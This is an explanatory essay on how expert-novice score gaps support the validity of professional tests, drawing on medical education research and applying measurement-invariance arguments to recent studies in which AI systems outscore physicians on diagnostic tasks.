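# Interpreting AI systems that outscore human experts on expert-validated tests

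## What a gap between experts and novices shows about a test

People who design tests of professional skill, from multiple-choice papers to exams in which a doctor interviews an actor playing a patient, need evidence that higher scores go with greater skill. Very often, they cite the fact that specialists score higher than trainees. This evidence comes from people, and even for people it may be weaker than it looks. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score higher than most specialists on some of these tests, and the same reasoning would imply that they are also more skilled. Most of the debate about how strongly a gap between experts and novices supports a test has taken place in medical education, where such comparisons are routine.

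### Validity and the evidence for it

A construct is the skill or knowledge that a test's makers want to measure, such as clinical reasoning or suturing. Nobody observes a construct directly. An examiner scores answers or a performance and then explains the score by the construct, and that explanation can be wrong.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores. This definition follows *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). On this definition, a test is never valid or invalid by itself. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) compares this to the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors still use the test to follow patients after treatment for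 prostate cancer. They no longer widely recommend it for finding the cancer in the general population, where a high level is a poor sign of cancer because men without the disease often have one too.

The handbook's scheme has five sources of evidence for an interpretation. Cook and Hatala illustrate them with a checklist for scoring trainees as they practise lumbar puncture (drawing spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back) on a model. Evidence from content concerns whether the items cover the skill; the checklist's makers took theirs from an analysis of the procedure and from agreement among experts. Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the parts of the measurement are consistent with one another, for instance whether two raters give the same trainee similar marks. Evidence from relations to other variables concerns whether scores rise and fall with outside measures they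 ought to track, such as supervisors' ratings. Evidence from consequences concerns what happens once a hospital adopts the test, particularly whether complications in real patients decline.

The remaining source is response process, which includes a test taker's thoughts, strategies and behaviour while reading a task and working out a solution (Ercikan and Pellegrino, *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*). Researchers study it by having people think aloud, by tracking their eyes, or by logging clicks and response times. (Cook and Hatala also include careless raters and cheating, because both weaken the link between a performance and its recorded score.) The process matters because, if pupils can answer a mathematics question with a memorised routine, those who do so get the same mark as those who reason, and the mark is poor evidence of reasoning. Ercikan and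 Pellegrino argue that other kinds of validity evidence have questionable value without support from response processes, but they report that test makers rarely collect evidence about those processes.

Test makers very often collect known-groups evidence. They take groups that should differ in the construct, such as experts and novices, and show that the groups' scores differ. This is a special case of evidence based on relations to other variables, in which the other variable is group membership.

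### How a known-groups study works

The researcher first has to choose the groups, and "expert" in such studies means the most experienced of the people available. *Evaluation of a Virtual Reality Percutaneous Nephrolithotomy (PCNL) Surgical Simulator* tested a trainer for keyhole removal of kidney stones. The 20 people who tried one module were 14 residents (doctors in specialist training), two radiologists and four senior urologists. *Assessing competency in less invasive surfactant administration* covers a way of giving newborns a substance that helps their lungs to open. Its ten experts had each done between seven and 30 unsupervised procedures, and seven is not many.

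Next comes a prediction about the order of the groups, ideally before anyone sees a score. Then everyone takes the test and the researcher compares the means. A raw difference in points is hard to interpret, since 12 points may be a lot on one test and nothing much on another, so researchers usually divide it by the spread of scores within the groups. The result is the standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d:

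d = (mean of experts − mean of novices) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, with each variance weighted by its group's size minus one. Suppose 20 specialists average 74 points, 20 trainees average 62, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. Then d = 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average specialist beats about 88% of the trainees, and a randomly chosen specialist beats a randomly chosen trainee about four times in five. By the kidney-stone study's convention, a d between 0.2 and 0.5 is small, so 1.2 is a big gap. A machine that scored 90 on this test would be 1.6 standard deviations above the specialists' mean and would outscore roughly 95% of them.

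A large gap between experts and novices can still be statistically uncertain. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* describes a model on which surgeons practise exposing blood vessels in the chest for breast reconstruction. On a general scale of surgical technique, the experts averaged 23.5 and the novices 18.9, with standard deviations of 3.42 and 2.65. If the groups were of equal size, d is about 1.5, larger than in the invented example. Yet the p-value was 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the task-specific checklist, the averages were 10.0 and 9.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper nevertheless reports these results under the heading "construct validity" and calls the model "validated" in its title.

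The problem is in the last step, which makes the natural inference that the scores reflect the construct because the experts have more of it and scored higher.

### Why a gap adds little and a missing gap counts for a lot

David Cook, a physician and education researcher at the Mayo Clinic, criticized this inference in 2015 and again a year later with Rose Hatala. He objected that the comparison is confounded, because experts differ from novices not only in the construct but in many other ways, any of which might produce the gap. Cook and Hatala give the example of a test that is meant to measure suturing but measures only sterile technique. Senior physicians will outscore third-year medical students on it because they are also better at sterile technique, and the researchers will wrongly report evidence that their test measures suturing. In an actual study, nobody knows beforehand what the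 test measures, since the study is meant to find that out.

Cook gives a blunter version, the "grey hair index", which he credits to Geoffrey Norman, a researcher on medical expertise at McMaster University in Canada. It is an imagined test that measures clinical skill by counting the grey hairs on a doctor's head. Students would have the fewest, residents more, and senior staff the most, as predicted. The d would be large, and with enough participants the p-value would be tiny. The index would pass every step of a known-groups study, yet it is useless as a measure of skill. Adding more levels of training wouldn't expose the problem, because grey hair increases with seniority.

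Experts and novices in real studies can differ in many ways besides the skill being tested. In the surfactant study, the experts had a median age of 48 and 20 years of clinical experience, while the novices had medians of 31 and three. A test that measured only grey hair would very probably have separated the two groups, and so might one that measured general steadiness of hand, ease with equipment, or comfort with being observed. The gap by itself therefore can't show whether the scores reflect the skill or something else that comes with two decades of work. This doesn't make the surfactant scores bad, and the researchers had other evidence for them, including a rating form whose content 153 specialists from 14 countries had helped to develop.

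Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, had already made a related point about theories of expertise. Experts probably know more than novices about everything in their field, including mechanisms of disease, rare presentations, the relative odds of different diagnoses, and past cases. A researcher who believes that expertise consists in knowing the odds will therefore find that experts know them better, and researchers with rival theories will likewise find the expert advantage their theories predict. Each theory requires such an advantage, but finding one is not enough to establish the theory.

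A missing gap between experts and novices is stronger evidence about what a test measures than a gap is. If a test measures suturing, and senior surgeons suture better than students, then the surgeons ought to score higher, and if they don't, something is wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a test that measures suturing shows a gap 95 times in 100, and that a test that measures something else still shows one 80 times in 100, because experts do better on nearly everything. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the test measures suturing should move to about 54% after seeing a gap, but to 20% after seeing none.

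This conclusion depends on the assumption that a test of something else would show a gap 80 times in 100. If a researcher could compare groups that differ in little except suturing (surgeons and other hospital doctors of the same age and seniority, perhaps), such a test might show a gap only 20 times in 100, and finding one would raise the probability that the test measures suturing to about 83%. Cook's argument therefore allows for informative comparisons, and he considers them most interesting when groups that should differ do not, or when groups that should be alike differ. The usual design, which compares students with senior staff, is close to the least informative available, and also the easiest to run. In a review of 417 studies of simulation-based tests for health professionals, Cook and colleagues found that 306 reported a comparison of experts with novices, and 138 of those reported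 no other validity evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared scores with a separate measure.

### When the experts score lower

The prediction that experts will outscore novices assumes both that the test measures some quality and that experts have more of it. If no gap appears, either assumption may be wrong, so a missing gap does not by itself show that the test is bad.

Norman recounts that the best single measure of chess expertise was recall of a position from the middle of a game. After viewing the board for five seconds, experts could replace about 80% of the pieces. Researchers tried the same thing with doctors and patients' details, but failed far more often than they succeeded. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, students, residents and internists (specialists in adult internal medicine) read case histories, gave diagnoses and took three kinds of memory test. The students consistently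 beat the internists. This result is a poor reason to conclude that the tests failed to measure memory for cases, or that the students were the better doctors. Norman's explanation is that a chess player has to keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little by gathering and remembering large amounts of data about a patient. Kidney medicine may be an exception, because part of the skill is making sense of laboratory values, and some studies have found that experts remember the numbers better.

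The best-known case of experts scoring below novices comes from a test in real use, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of stations and carry out a task at each, often interviewing someone trained to play a patient. Examiners can score a station with a checklist, ticking off each question or action the candidate completes, or with a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the candidate did. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) had 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 residents and 14 family physicians conduct two 15-minute interviews. The physicians scored highest of the three groups on the global ratings but lowest on the checklists.

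How experts and novices work can explain the contrast, but differences in the patients or the time allowed can't, because both scores came from the same interviews. When a patient complains of low mood, a clerk might ask about sleep, appetite, concentration, alcohol, family history and medication, and earn a tick for each. An experienced physician might hear something in the first few minutes that suggests a diagnosis, ask only the few questions that would distinguish it from the nearest alternative, and leave half the boxes empty. In the 2008 commentary *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley writes that experts generally do badly on such checklists because they reach decisions in fewer steps. She adds that the lists tend to contain only questions that every expert on a panel could agree to include, and that many of these, such as when the symptom started or what medicines the patient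 takes, require no particular medical knowledge to ask. Norman calls thoroughness a poor measure of expertise.

Chumley also describes the opposite failure, in which different levels of skill earn the same marks. Two students ask a patient with a headache about vision and nausea, one because something the patient said suggested migraine, and the other because they ask every patient those questions. Both get the same marks. A physician watching could tell that the first student was thinking about the causes of headache, but the checklist score doesn't show this. Chumley wanted examiners to look at how candidates gather information and organise what they know. She suggested pairing the interviews with other instruments, including the script concordance test, which scores judgements about how new information affects a diagnosis.

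The physicians' lead on the global ratings doesn't show that those ratings measured skill better than the checklists did. An examiner watching an interview can often tell an experienced physician from a student within a minute, if only by age, and an overall impression is the kind of score that this knowledge could bias. The physicians' lead is a known-groups result, so Cook's objection applies to it as much as to any other.

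The finding is also less general than its fame would suggest. In 2019, Wood and Pugh re-examined the accepted view of checklists, noting that it rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed three sittings of a nine-station OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, 27 stations in all. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales were for most stations. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, likewise found that both a checklist and a global rating separated levels of expertise. Its checklist scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which the researchers thought might explain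 the difference from earlier work.

These results don't quite contradict Hodges and colleagues. All of Wood and Pugh's candidates were residents, while the physicians with low checklist scores in 1999 had finished training. Perhaps checklist scores rise while people are still learning to be complete and fall later, once they have learned what they can leave out. The evidence for the later fall is weak, since it comes from two psychiatry interviews with 14 physicians, and the ultrasound result suggests that much depends on the task and on how the checklist is written. It is still possible for a group to have more of the construct and score lower because its members work in a way that the people who wrote the scoring rules did not have in mind.

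### What the argument leaves unstated

Inferring that "a higher score means more skill" from "specialists score higher than trainees" requires assuming that all test takers reach their answers in broadly similar ways. Known-groups studies rarely state this assumption. If it holds, a difference in score is likely to come from how well people carry out that similar process, but if it doesn't, the same score can mean different things for different people, as it did for the two students with the headache patient. The assumption is related to measurement invariance, the statistical property that people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.

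Research on doctors provides some evidence for the known-groups argument. According to Norman, groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster watched experienced clinicians and students interview people playing patients in the early 1970s. One group had them think aloud, and the other reviewed a videotape with them afterwards. Both groups hoped to find the process that made someone an expert, but they found that experts and students used the same one. Within a few minutes they had several possible diagnoses in mind, and they then gathered information to rule them in or out. The experts' hypotheses were better, though they didn't form more of them or form them faster, and the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final answer. This supports the known-groups argument because a test that depends on the quality of those hypotheses puts clerks and physicians on something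 like a common scale.

The way people work through a problem varies with the person and the problem, even among people with similar schooling. Later studies that Norman reviews found that experts explaining a case mentioned less basic science than relative novices did. When the cases were very difficult ones in kidney medicine, however, the experts mentioned far more of it and were much more successful. Ercikan and Pellegrino note that response-process data can help examine whether test takers of different ability or from different groups work in similar ways. Test makers seldom check this. That is partly excusable with human candidates, who share the ordinary limits of human memory and attention and, in a field like medicine, much of their training.

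## The case for taking an above-expert score as expert capability

A medical board licenses every candidate who scores high enough on its exam, without checking how they reached their answers. One candidate may have reasoned from physiology and another may have remembered a similar patient. If exam answers are good enough for judging people, then an AI system that answers the same questions better than most specialists should get the same credit. Anyone who wants to withhold that credit needs to give a reason that applies to the AI system but not to the human candidates.

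Ercikan and Pellegrino reported that test makers rarely collect evidence of how people arrive at their answers, so not knowing how a machine arrives at its answers is not by itself a reason to discount its score. The case for taking the score as expert capability also doesn't have to rest on the gap between experts and novices. Suppose a test consists of the cases of real patients whose diagnoses later became clear. Naming the right disease from the information available at the time is a large part of what people mean by diagnostic skill, so a correct answer counts as a success whether a person or a machine gives it.

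Supporters of this view argue that the variety of the tests makes irrelevant cues an unlikely explanation for the high scores. An irrelevant cue is a feature of a question, answer set or scoring rule that helps a test taker score without the skill. Blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but it almost never produces the right disease when the test taker has to write one down unprompted. A system can't have memorised the answers to cases that nobody has published. And a cue in one test should be useless in another that different people wrote in a different format.

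An example with invented numbers shows how much variety could add to the evidence. Suppose a system without the skill has a 30% chance of beating the specialists on any one test by using some cue, and a system with the skill always beats them. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the system has the skill should be 77% confident after one win. If five tests have unrelated cues, an unskilled system would win all five only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so five wins should raise that confidence to 99.8%. But if all five tests shared the same cue, the confidence would stay at 77% after the first win. The argument therefore depends on both the number of tests and how much they differ.

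### Six experiments on a model from 2024

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from 2024. These are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Five experiments used the early release, o1-preview, and the sixth used o1 itself. OpenAI had replaced both by the time the results appeared.

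The best-known experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences, difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes for teaching. Developers have tested diagnostic software on such cases since the 1950s. The model wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and two physicians graded each list. The correct diagnosis was at the top of the list in 52% of cases and somewhere on it in 78.3%. Counting near misses and helpful suggestions raises the latter figure to 97.9%. The model also chose the next diagnostic test in 136 of the cases. The physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of these and unhelpful in 1.5%.

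The model might have seen some of these published cases in training. Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.59). Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, one of five outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, concluded that contamination was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. The percentages imply that only about 34 of the 143 cases were newer, too few to reveal a modest effect of memory. Still, 73.5% is a high score for this series. In an earlier study summarised in a Nature Medicine commentary, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), 20 internists had the right diagnosis among their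 top ten in 44.4% of 302 such cases.

The next four experiments covered other parts of a doctor's reasoning:

- On 20 virtual patients designed for assessing trainees, two physicians graded the written reasoning on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks for 78 of 80 responses, attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) for 28 of 80, and residents for 16 of 72. It had no significant advantage at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor cannot afford to miss.
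- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, with a scoring scheme that 25 physicians had helped to develop, the model's median score was 89%. Physicians with their usual reference sources had a median of 34%.
- On six diagnostic cases that researchers had deliberately never released, the medians were 97% for the model and 74% for physicians with their usual sources.
- On five primary care cases, the task was to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4. The 553 practitioners who had taken the same cases varied much more in their estimates, and the model was far more accurate than they were on a case of suspected heart disease.

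The abstract's claim that the model was ahead of the physicians in every experiment is too strong. The model's lead was not statistically significant on the dangerous conditions, and it narrowly missed significance on the unreleased cases (p = 0.055). The unreleased cases best exclude memorisation, but there were only six.

### Borrowed scores and a direct comparison

All the physicians' scores in those five experiments came from earlier publications, and Brodeur and colleagues added o1-preview's results. Scoring written answers involves judgement. If the two physicians who graded o1-preview were more generous than the earlier graders, that alone would increase the model's lead.

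On the management cases, GPT-4 had a median score of 42% in the earlier study, and o1-preview more than doubled that. The newer model may simply have been much better, but comparing it against scores borrowed from that study doesn't separate improvement from lenient grading. The two new graders agreed with each other fairly well, but that doesn't show they would have agreed with the old ones. Leniency is unlikely to explain the lead over physicians on these cases, which the paper's statistical model estimated at 48 points, but it could explain a good part of the 20-point lead on the unreleased cases.

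The sixth experiment avoids this difficulty. It used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, at three stages of care: triage (the first sorting by urgency), assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses, working from text. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing where each came from. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

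| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It led by nine of 76 patients at that stage and by two of 76 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

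Since the same graders marked everyone on the same patients, lenient grading can't explain the lead. Memorisation is a poor explanation too, because the cases came from private hospital records. Those records were also unedited, whereas a clinician has usually tidied up teaching cases. The graders saw only lists of diagnoses, so a senior doctor could not earn marks by seeming confident in person.

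The blinding was good but probably not perfect. When asked whether a person or a machine wrote each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and guessed correctly for 15.2%. Both figures seem to be shares of all the lists, which would mean this grader guessed on about one list in six and was nearly always right. The other grader almost never guessed. A grader who recognises a machine's list may not favour it, and one grader recognising a minority of lists is a small flaw compared with having no common graders. The graders also gave identical scores only 54% of the time, which adds noise but no obvious bias.

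Critics mostly accepted the result but objected to how people might interpret it. Carneiro complained that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, when the task was to give a second opinion on paper. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called the gap at triage genuine but said nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong; its errors might cluster among the elderly or people who don't speak English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London praised the method as "exemplary" but doubted that results from Boston would carry over to a London hospital. Brodeur and colleagues noted that emergency doctors often care more about where to send a patient and what to do immediately than about the final diagnosis. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, was more favourable to the model than most. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test,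 an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), he described such a system as "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", and saw how to introduce it into hospital work as the open question.

### Cases that unfold by questions and tests

In all of Brodeur's experiments, somebody else had gathered the information. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth doing, and a system might be good at reading a finished file without being able to put one together. Microsoft designed a test of this skill and a system, MAI-DxO, to take the test. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the method. *Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, and Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

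The test uses 304 cases from the same New England Journal series but reveals very little of each case at the start. A case might open with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils that antibiotics have not helped. The test taker, human or machine, can ask a question, order a medical test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full file and releases only the information requested. It refuses vague requests. If the test taker orders a medical test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would reveal that the idea was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

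Another language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if treatment would stay largely the same. In the preprint, the judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, so the two might have made the same mistakes. Nori and colleagues had physicians independently grade 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of them.

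MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, who between them keep a ranked list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for errors. In an example from Nori and colleagues, a patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the start that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, ordered a test to confirm the answer, and got the diagnosis right for $795. An examiner would probably give a trainee who did this high marks for the process as well as the answer.

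In the Science version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The emergency cases matter because the preprint had used only the journal's cases, and Nori and colleagues had acknowledged not knowing whether the advantage would extend to everyday illness.

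Memorisation is harder to exclude here than in the Boston comparison. For the preprint, the researchers held back the 56 newest journal cases, most of which appeared after the models' training text ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. But the best results in the later study came with the newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Syzov, 2026, *Microsoft says its artificial intelligence surpasses doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases*, in Ukrainian). Newer models' training text may include more of these cases.

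### How many different tests there really are

The commentary in Nature Medicine lists eight comparisons of doctors with AI systems from 2024 to 2026, Brodeur's among them, and the AI has the higher score in every one. Four of the others go well beyond written case reports:

| Task | Doctors compared | Doctors' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed consultations with actors playing patients; right diagnosis in first place | 20 in primary care | 66% | 78% |
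| Typed consultations with skin photographs, heart traces and documents; right diagnosis in the top three | 19 in primary care | 68% | 80% |
| Care over several visits; appropriate plan at the first visit | 21 in primary care | 72% | 95% |
| Simulated emergency department built from patient records; right diagnosis | 10 from internal medicine, radiology, and blood and cancer medicine | 78.1% | 87.8% |

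These tasks require different skills, and the systems came from Google and OpenAI. It is hard to think of a single cue that would help with a treatment plan, a skin photograph and a hospital record.

The eight comparisons overlap, though. Brodeur's management cases and unreleased cases, and the physicians' scores on them, came from two other studies on the list. Brodeur, Microsoft and another of the eight all used cases from the New England Journal series. The three studies with actors share a typed format that, according to the commentary, was unfamiliar to the doctors. A sceptic might reasonably count three or four separate tests. With the invented numbers above, wins on three unrelated tests would still justify 97% confidence.

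A cue common to all the tests could undermine this argument, and Brodeur and colleagues name a candidate. Many medical tests for AI depend on clinicians who have selected and cleaned up the facts of a case, which may inflate the score of a system that would struggle with raw information. The Boston records are the best evidence against this explanation, but even there a nurse or doctor had already decided what was worth writing down. The systems also don't succeed on every test. According to the commentary, a model with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice medical questions can still do badly at weighing new information in the script concordance tests that Chumley recommended.

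People draw the same inference in hazard testing, where the concern is that a model might help someone misuse biology. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times on each of eight sets of biology questions. A model's answers vary from run to run, so repetition makes a lucky score unlikely. On a text-only subset of a virology test, the leading model of the time scored about twice as high as expert virologists. If a score indicates the same capability in a model as in a virologist, this result is a reason for alarm, and a developer who dismissed it as a quirk of the test would be taking a considerable risk.

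### Who the experts were

News reports can easily turn above-expert scores into the claim that AI beats most experts. Whether that claim is justified depends on which specialists took the test, how many there were, and the conditions under which they took it.

In Microsoft's preprint, the baseline was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, accurately called the comparison group in the later study "general physicians". This matters because a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist rather than try to finish the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues wrote that nobody should expect one doctor to master the whole range of these cases, and asked whether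 the proper comparison was an individual or a hospital team. Microsoft has not compared its system with specialist teams. In the Boston experiment, the two physicians were internal medicine specialists working on emergency patients, which is closer to their own field but not quite in it.

The number of experts tested limits what a study can show about most experts. If a system were better than exactly half of all doctors, two doctors picked at random would both score below it one time in four. The Boston study compared o1 with only two physicians, whose scores differed by between five and nine points. A third who beat the better one by the same margin would nearly have matched o1 at the second stage and would have outscored it at admission. The preprint's 21 doctors are much stronger evidence. If they had been picked at random, all 21 would score below an average system only about once in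 two million tries. The best of them solved 41% of the cases, about half of MAI-DxO's score. They were volunteers, not a random sample, but no plausible bias in recruitment would close a gap that large.

Sometimes the experts' average score is enough to show that a system beat most of them. If physicians averaged 36% on the journal cases and each did a similar number of cases, at most 43% of them can have reached MAI-DxO's 83%, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 36%. So MAI-DxO must have outscored most of the physicians. By the same reasoning, a score twice the virologists' average beats at least half of them, provided that they answered comparable questions. On the typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80% and the physicians averaged 47%, the averages alone don't prove that it beat most of them, though it very probably did.

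The tools doctors can use also affect their scores. The preprint's doctors solved 20% of cases without search engines or other outside sources, which were barred because the published cases were online and a search could have turned up the answer. In the later study, doctors scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without them, a difference that removes nearly a quarter of the machine's lead. In the trials from which Brodeur took the management and unreleased cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored only seven and two points higher, respectively, than physicians without it.

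The preprint set no time limit, yet the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They did about 36 cases each, or about seven hours of typing questions to a program about simulated patients. A doctor treating a real patient with a puzzling illness would return to the problem over days and ask colleagues. The preprint's doctors also saw only the 56 newest cases, while its headline figures for the machine cover all 304. The machine tended to score higher on those 56, so this mismatch did not favour it.

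Nearly all of these conditions lowered the human scores, so the leads probably overstate how far the systems surpass doctors. The systems would probably still outscore generalists working alone from text, given the size of the gap on the journal cases and the blinded result from Boston. The medical studies provide hardly any evidence about how the systems compare with specialists working in their own fields with their usual tools.

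Supporters of this view can concede that a system that outscores tired generalists might not outscore a panel of oncologists, or a hospital team with a week to think. A licensing board requires candidates only to meet a pass mark that most practising generalists could reach. If answers are a fair basis for judging a machine, a system that outscores tired generalists on hard cases has already done more than the board requires of people.

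## The case that evidence from human test takers does not carry over

A medical licensing board can judge human candidates by their answers alone because it already knows a lot about them, but it lacks this background knowledge about an AI system. Nearly all the candidates have been through medical school, and all of them forget most of what they read. A person with an ordinary memory who answers hundreds of hard questions correctly has very probably learned some medicine, and the board can assume they have many abilities it never tests.

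*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a general argument. Test makers calibrate a test by giving draft questions to a sample of the people it is for, fitting a statistical model to the answers, and dropping the questions that fit poorly. They then use the model to interpret later scores, and the interpretation holds for that population. For example, the SAT, the American college admissions test, is unsuitable for young children because its makers built it for older adolescents. *Position* calls it an "ontological error" to read a language model's score as a measure of the human trait without recalibrating the test.

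Sühr and colleagues use the bar exam to argue that evidence from human test takers doesn't carry over to AI systems. People who pass the exam very rarely cite court cases that don't exist, so a client can infer from the pass that a lawyer's precedents are real. Language models have passed it too, yet a federal judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up. The episode shows that nobody had checked whether an inference that is safe for people also holds for machines, though one episode doesn't show how often it fails. They also compare the mistake to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm and taking a reading of zero to mean that the robot has died. That comparison is a little unfair to exam scores, because a system that names the right disease has done at least part of what a diagnostician does.

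The argument contains two separate worries. The first is population mismatch. Test makers worked out how answers relate to skill in humans, and the relation may be different for a machine. A question about a rare enzyme disorder might separate doctors who have studied hard from those who haven't, yet fail to distinguish between models that all had the textbook in their training text. New calibration data could fix this mismatch. The second worry is construct mismatch. "Clinical reasoning" is a name for abilities that go together in doctors, partly because doctors acquire them through the same training. Those abilities might not go together in a machine, in which case the score would not measure a single quantity and testers would need a different concept.

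### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians have a formal condition for when scores mean the same thing in different groups. Sühr and colleagues take their version from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of answers, or the score they add up to. ξ (xi) is the construct, and y is a particular level of it. The letter g stands for a group, such as physicians or language models. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of scoring at or below each possible score, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side describes the scores of group members with skill y, and the right side describes the scores of everyone with skill y. If the two are equal for every level and every group, the test is invariant, which means that once a test taker's skill is known, their group gives no further information about their score.

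Groups can have different averages on an invariant test. Specialists can outscore students, and so could a machine, as long as the difference comes entirely from ξ.

Since ξ is hidden, researchers have to test the condition indirectly, by modelling each question:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i. The intercept α_i is the expected score for someone at zero on the skill scale, the loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises with each unit of skill, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate the intercepts and loadings separately for each group and check whether they match.

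If a person and a model have equal totals but the model's intercepts are higher, some of the model's marks don't reflect skill, and it is less skilled than the person. Different loadings can mislead in either direction. Suppose people's totals follow 40 + 40ξ and a model's follow 40 + 20ξ, where ξ is skill. A total of 56 then means a skill of 0.4 in the person and 0.8 in the model, so reading the model's score on the human scale would underrate its skill by half. Mathematically, a lack of invariance is no more likely to inflate a score than to lower it, although people who cite invariance against AI scores usually have inflation in mind.

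Metric invariance means equal loadings, and scalar invariance means equal intercepts as well. Lin (2026) holds in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that researchers need at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ranked answers, before they interpret a difference between human and model averages as a difference in the construct.

### Two models with the same score

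An invented test shows why the gap between experts and novices can't supply this evidence. Let

Score = 40 + 40S + 40C

where S is skill and C is the use of irrelevant cues, both running from 0 to 1.

| Test taker | Skill (S) | Cue use (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0 | 48 |
| Expert | 0.8 | 0 | 72 |
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 84 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.1 | 84 |

The test makers run a known-groups study and find a gap of 24 points in the direction they predicted. All their data fit the formula 40 + 40S. The formula would fit equally well with an added term of 0C or 400C, because every person in the study had a C of zero. Testing ten thousand more people of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the 24-point gap but no information about the coefficient of C.

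Models A and B both beat the expert by 12 points, but Model A has no more skill than the novice, while Model B has more than the expert. The gap between the expert's and the novice's scores would be the same whichever model the examiner had, so someone who was 50% confident of having Model B should still be 50% confident after reading the validation study.

In the item model, cue use raises the intercept. People score 40 + 40S, while a machine that uses cues as Model A does scores 76 + 40S. At a skill of 0.2, a human novice gets 48 and Model A gets 84, which is a gross failure of invariance. Model B's intercept is only 44, so at full skill it scores 84 where a person would score 80, and taking its score at face value would be nearly right. Invariance can therefore fail badly for one model and hardly at all for another, so checking it for one model doesn't establish it for others.

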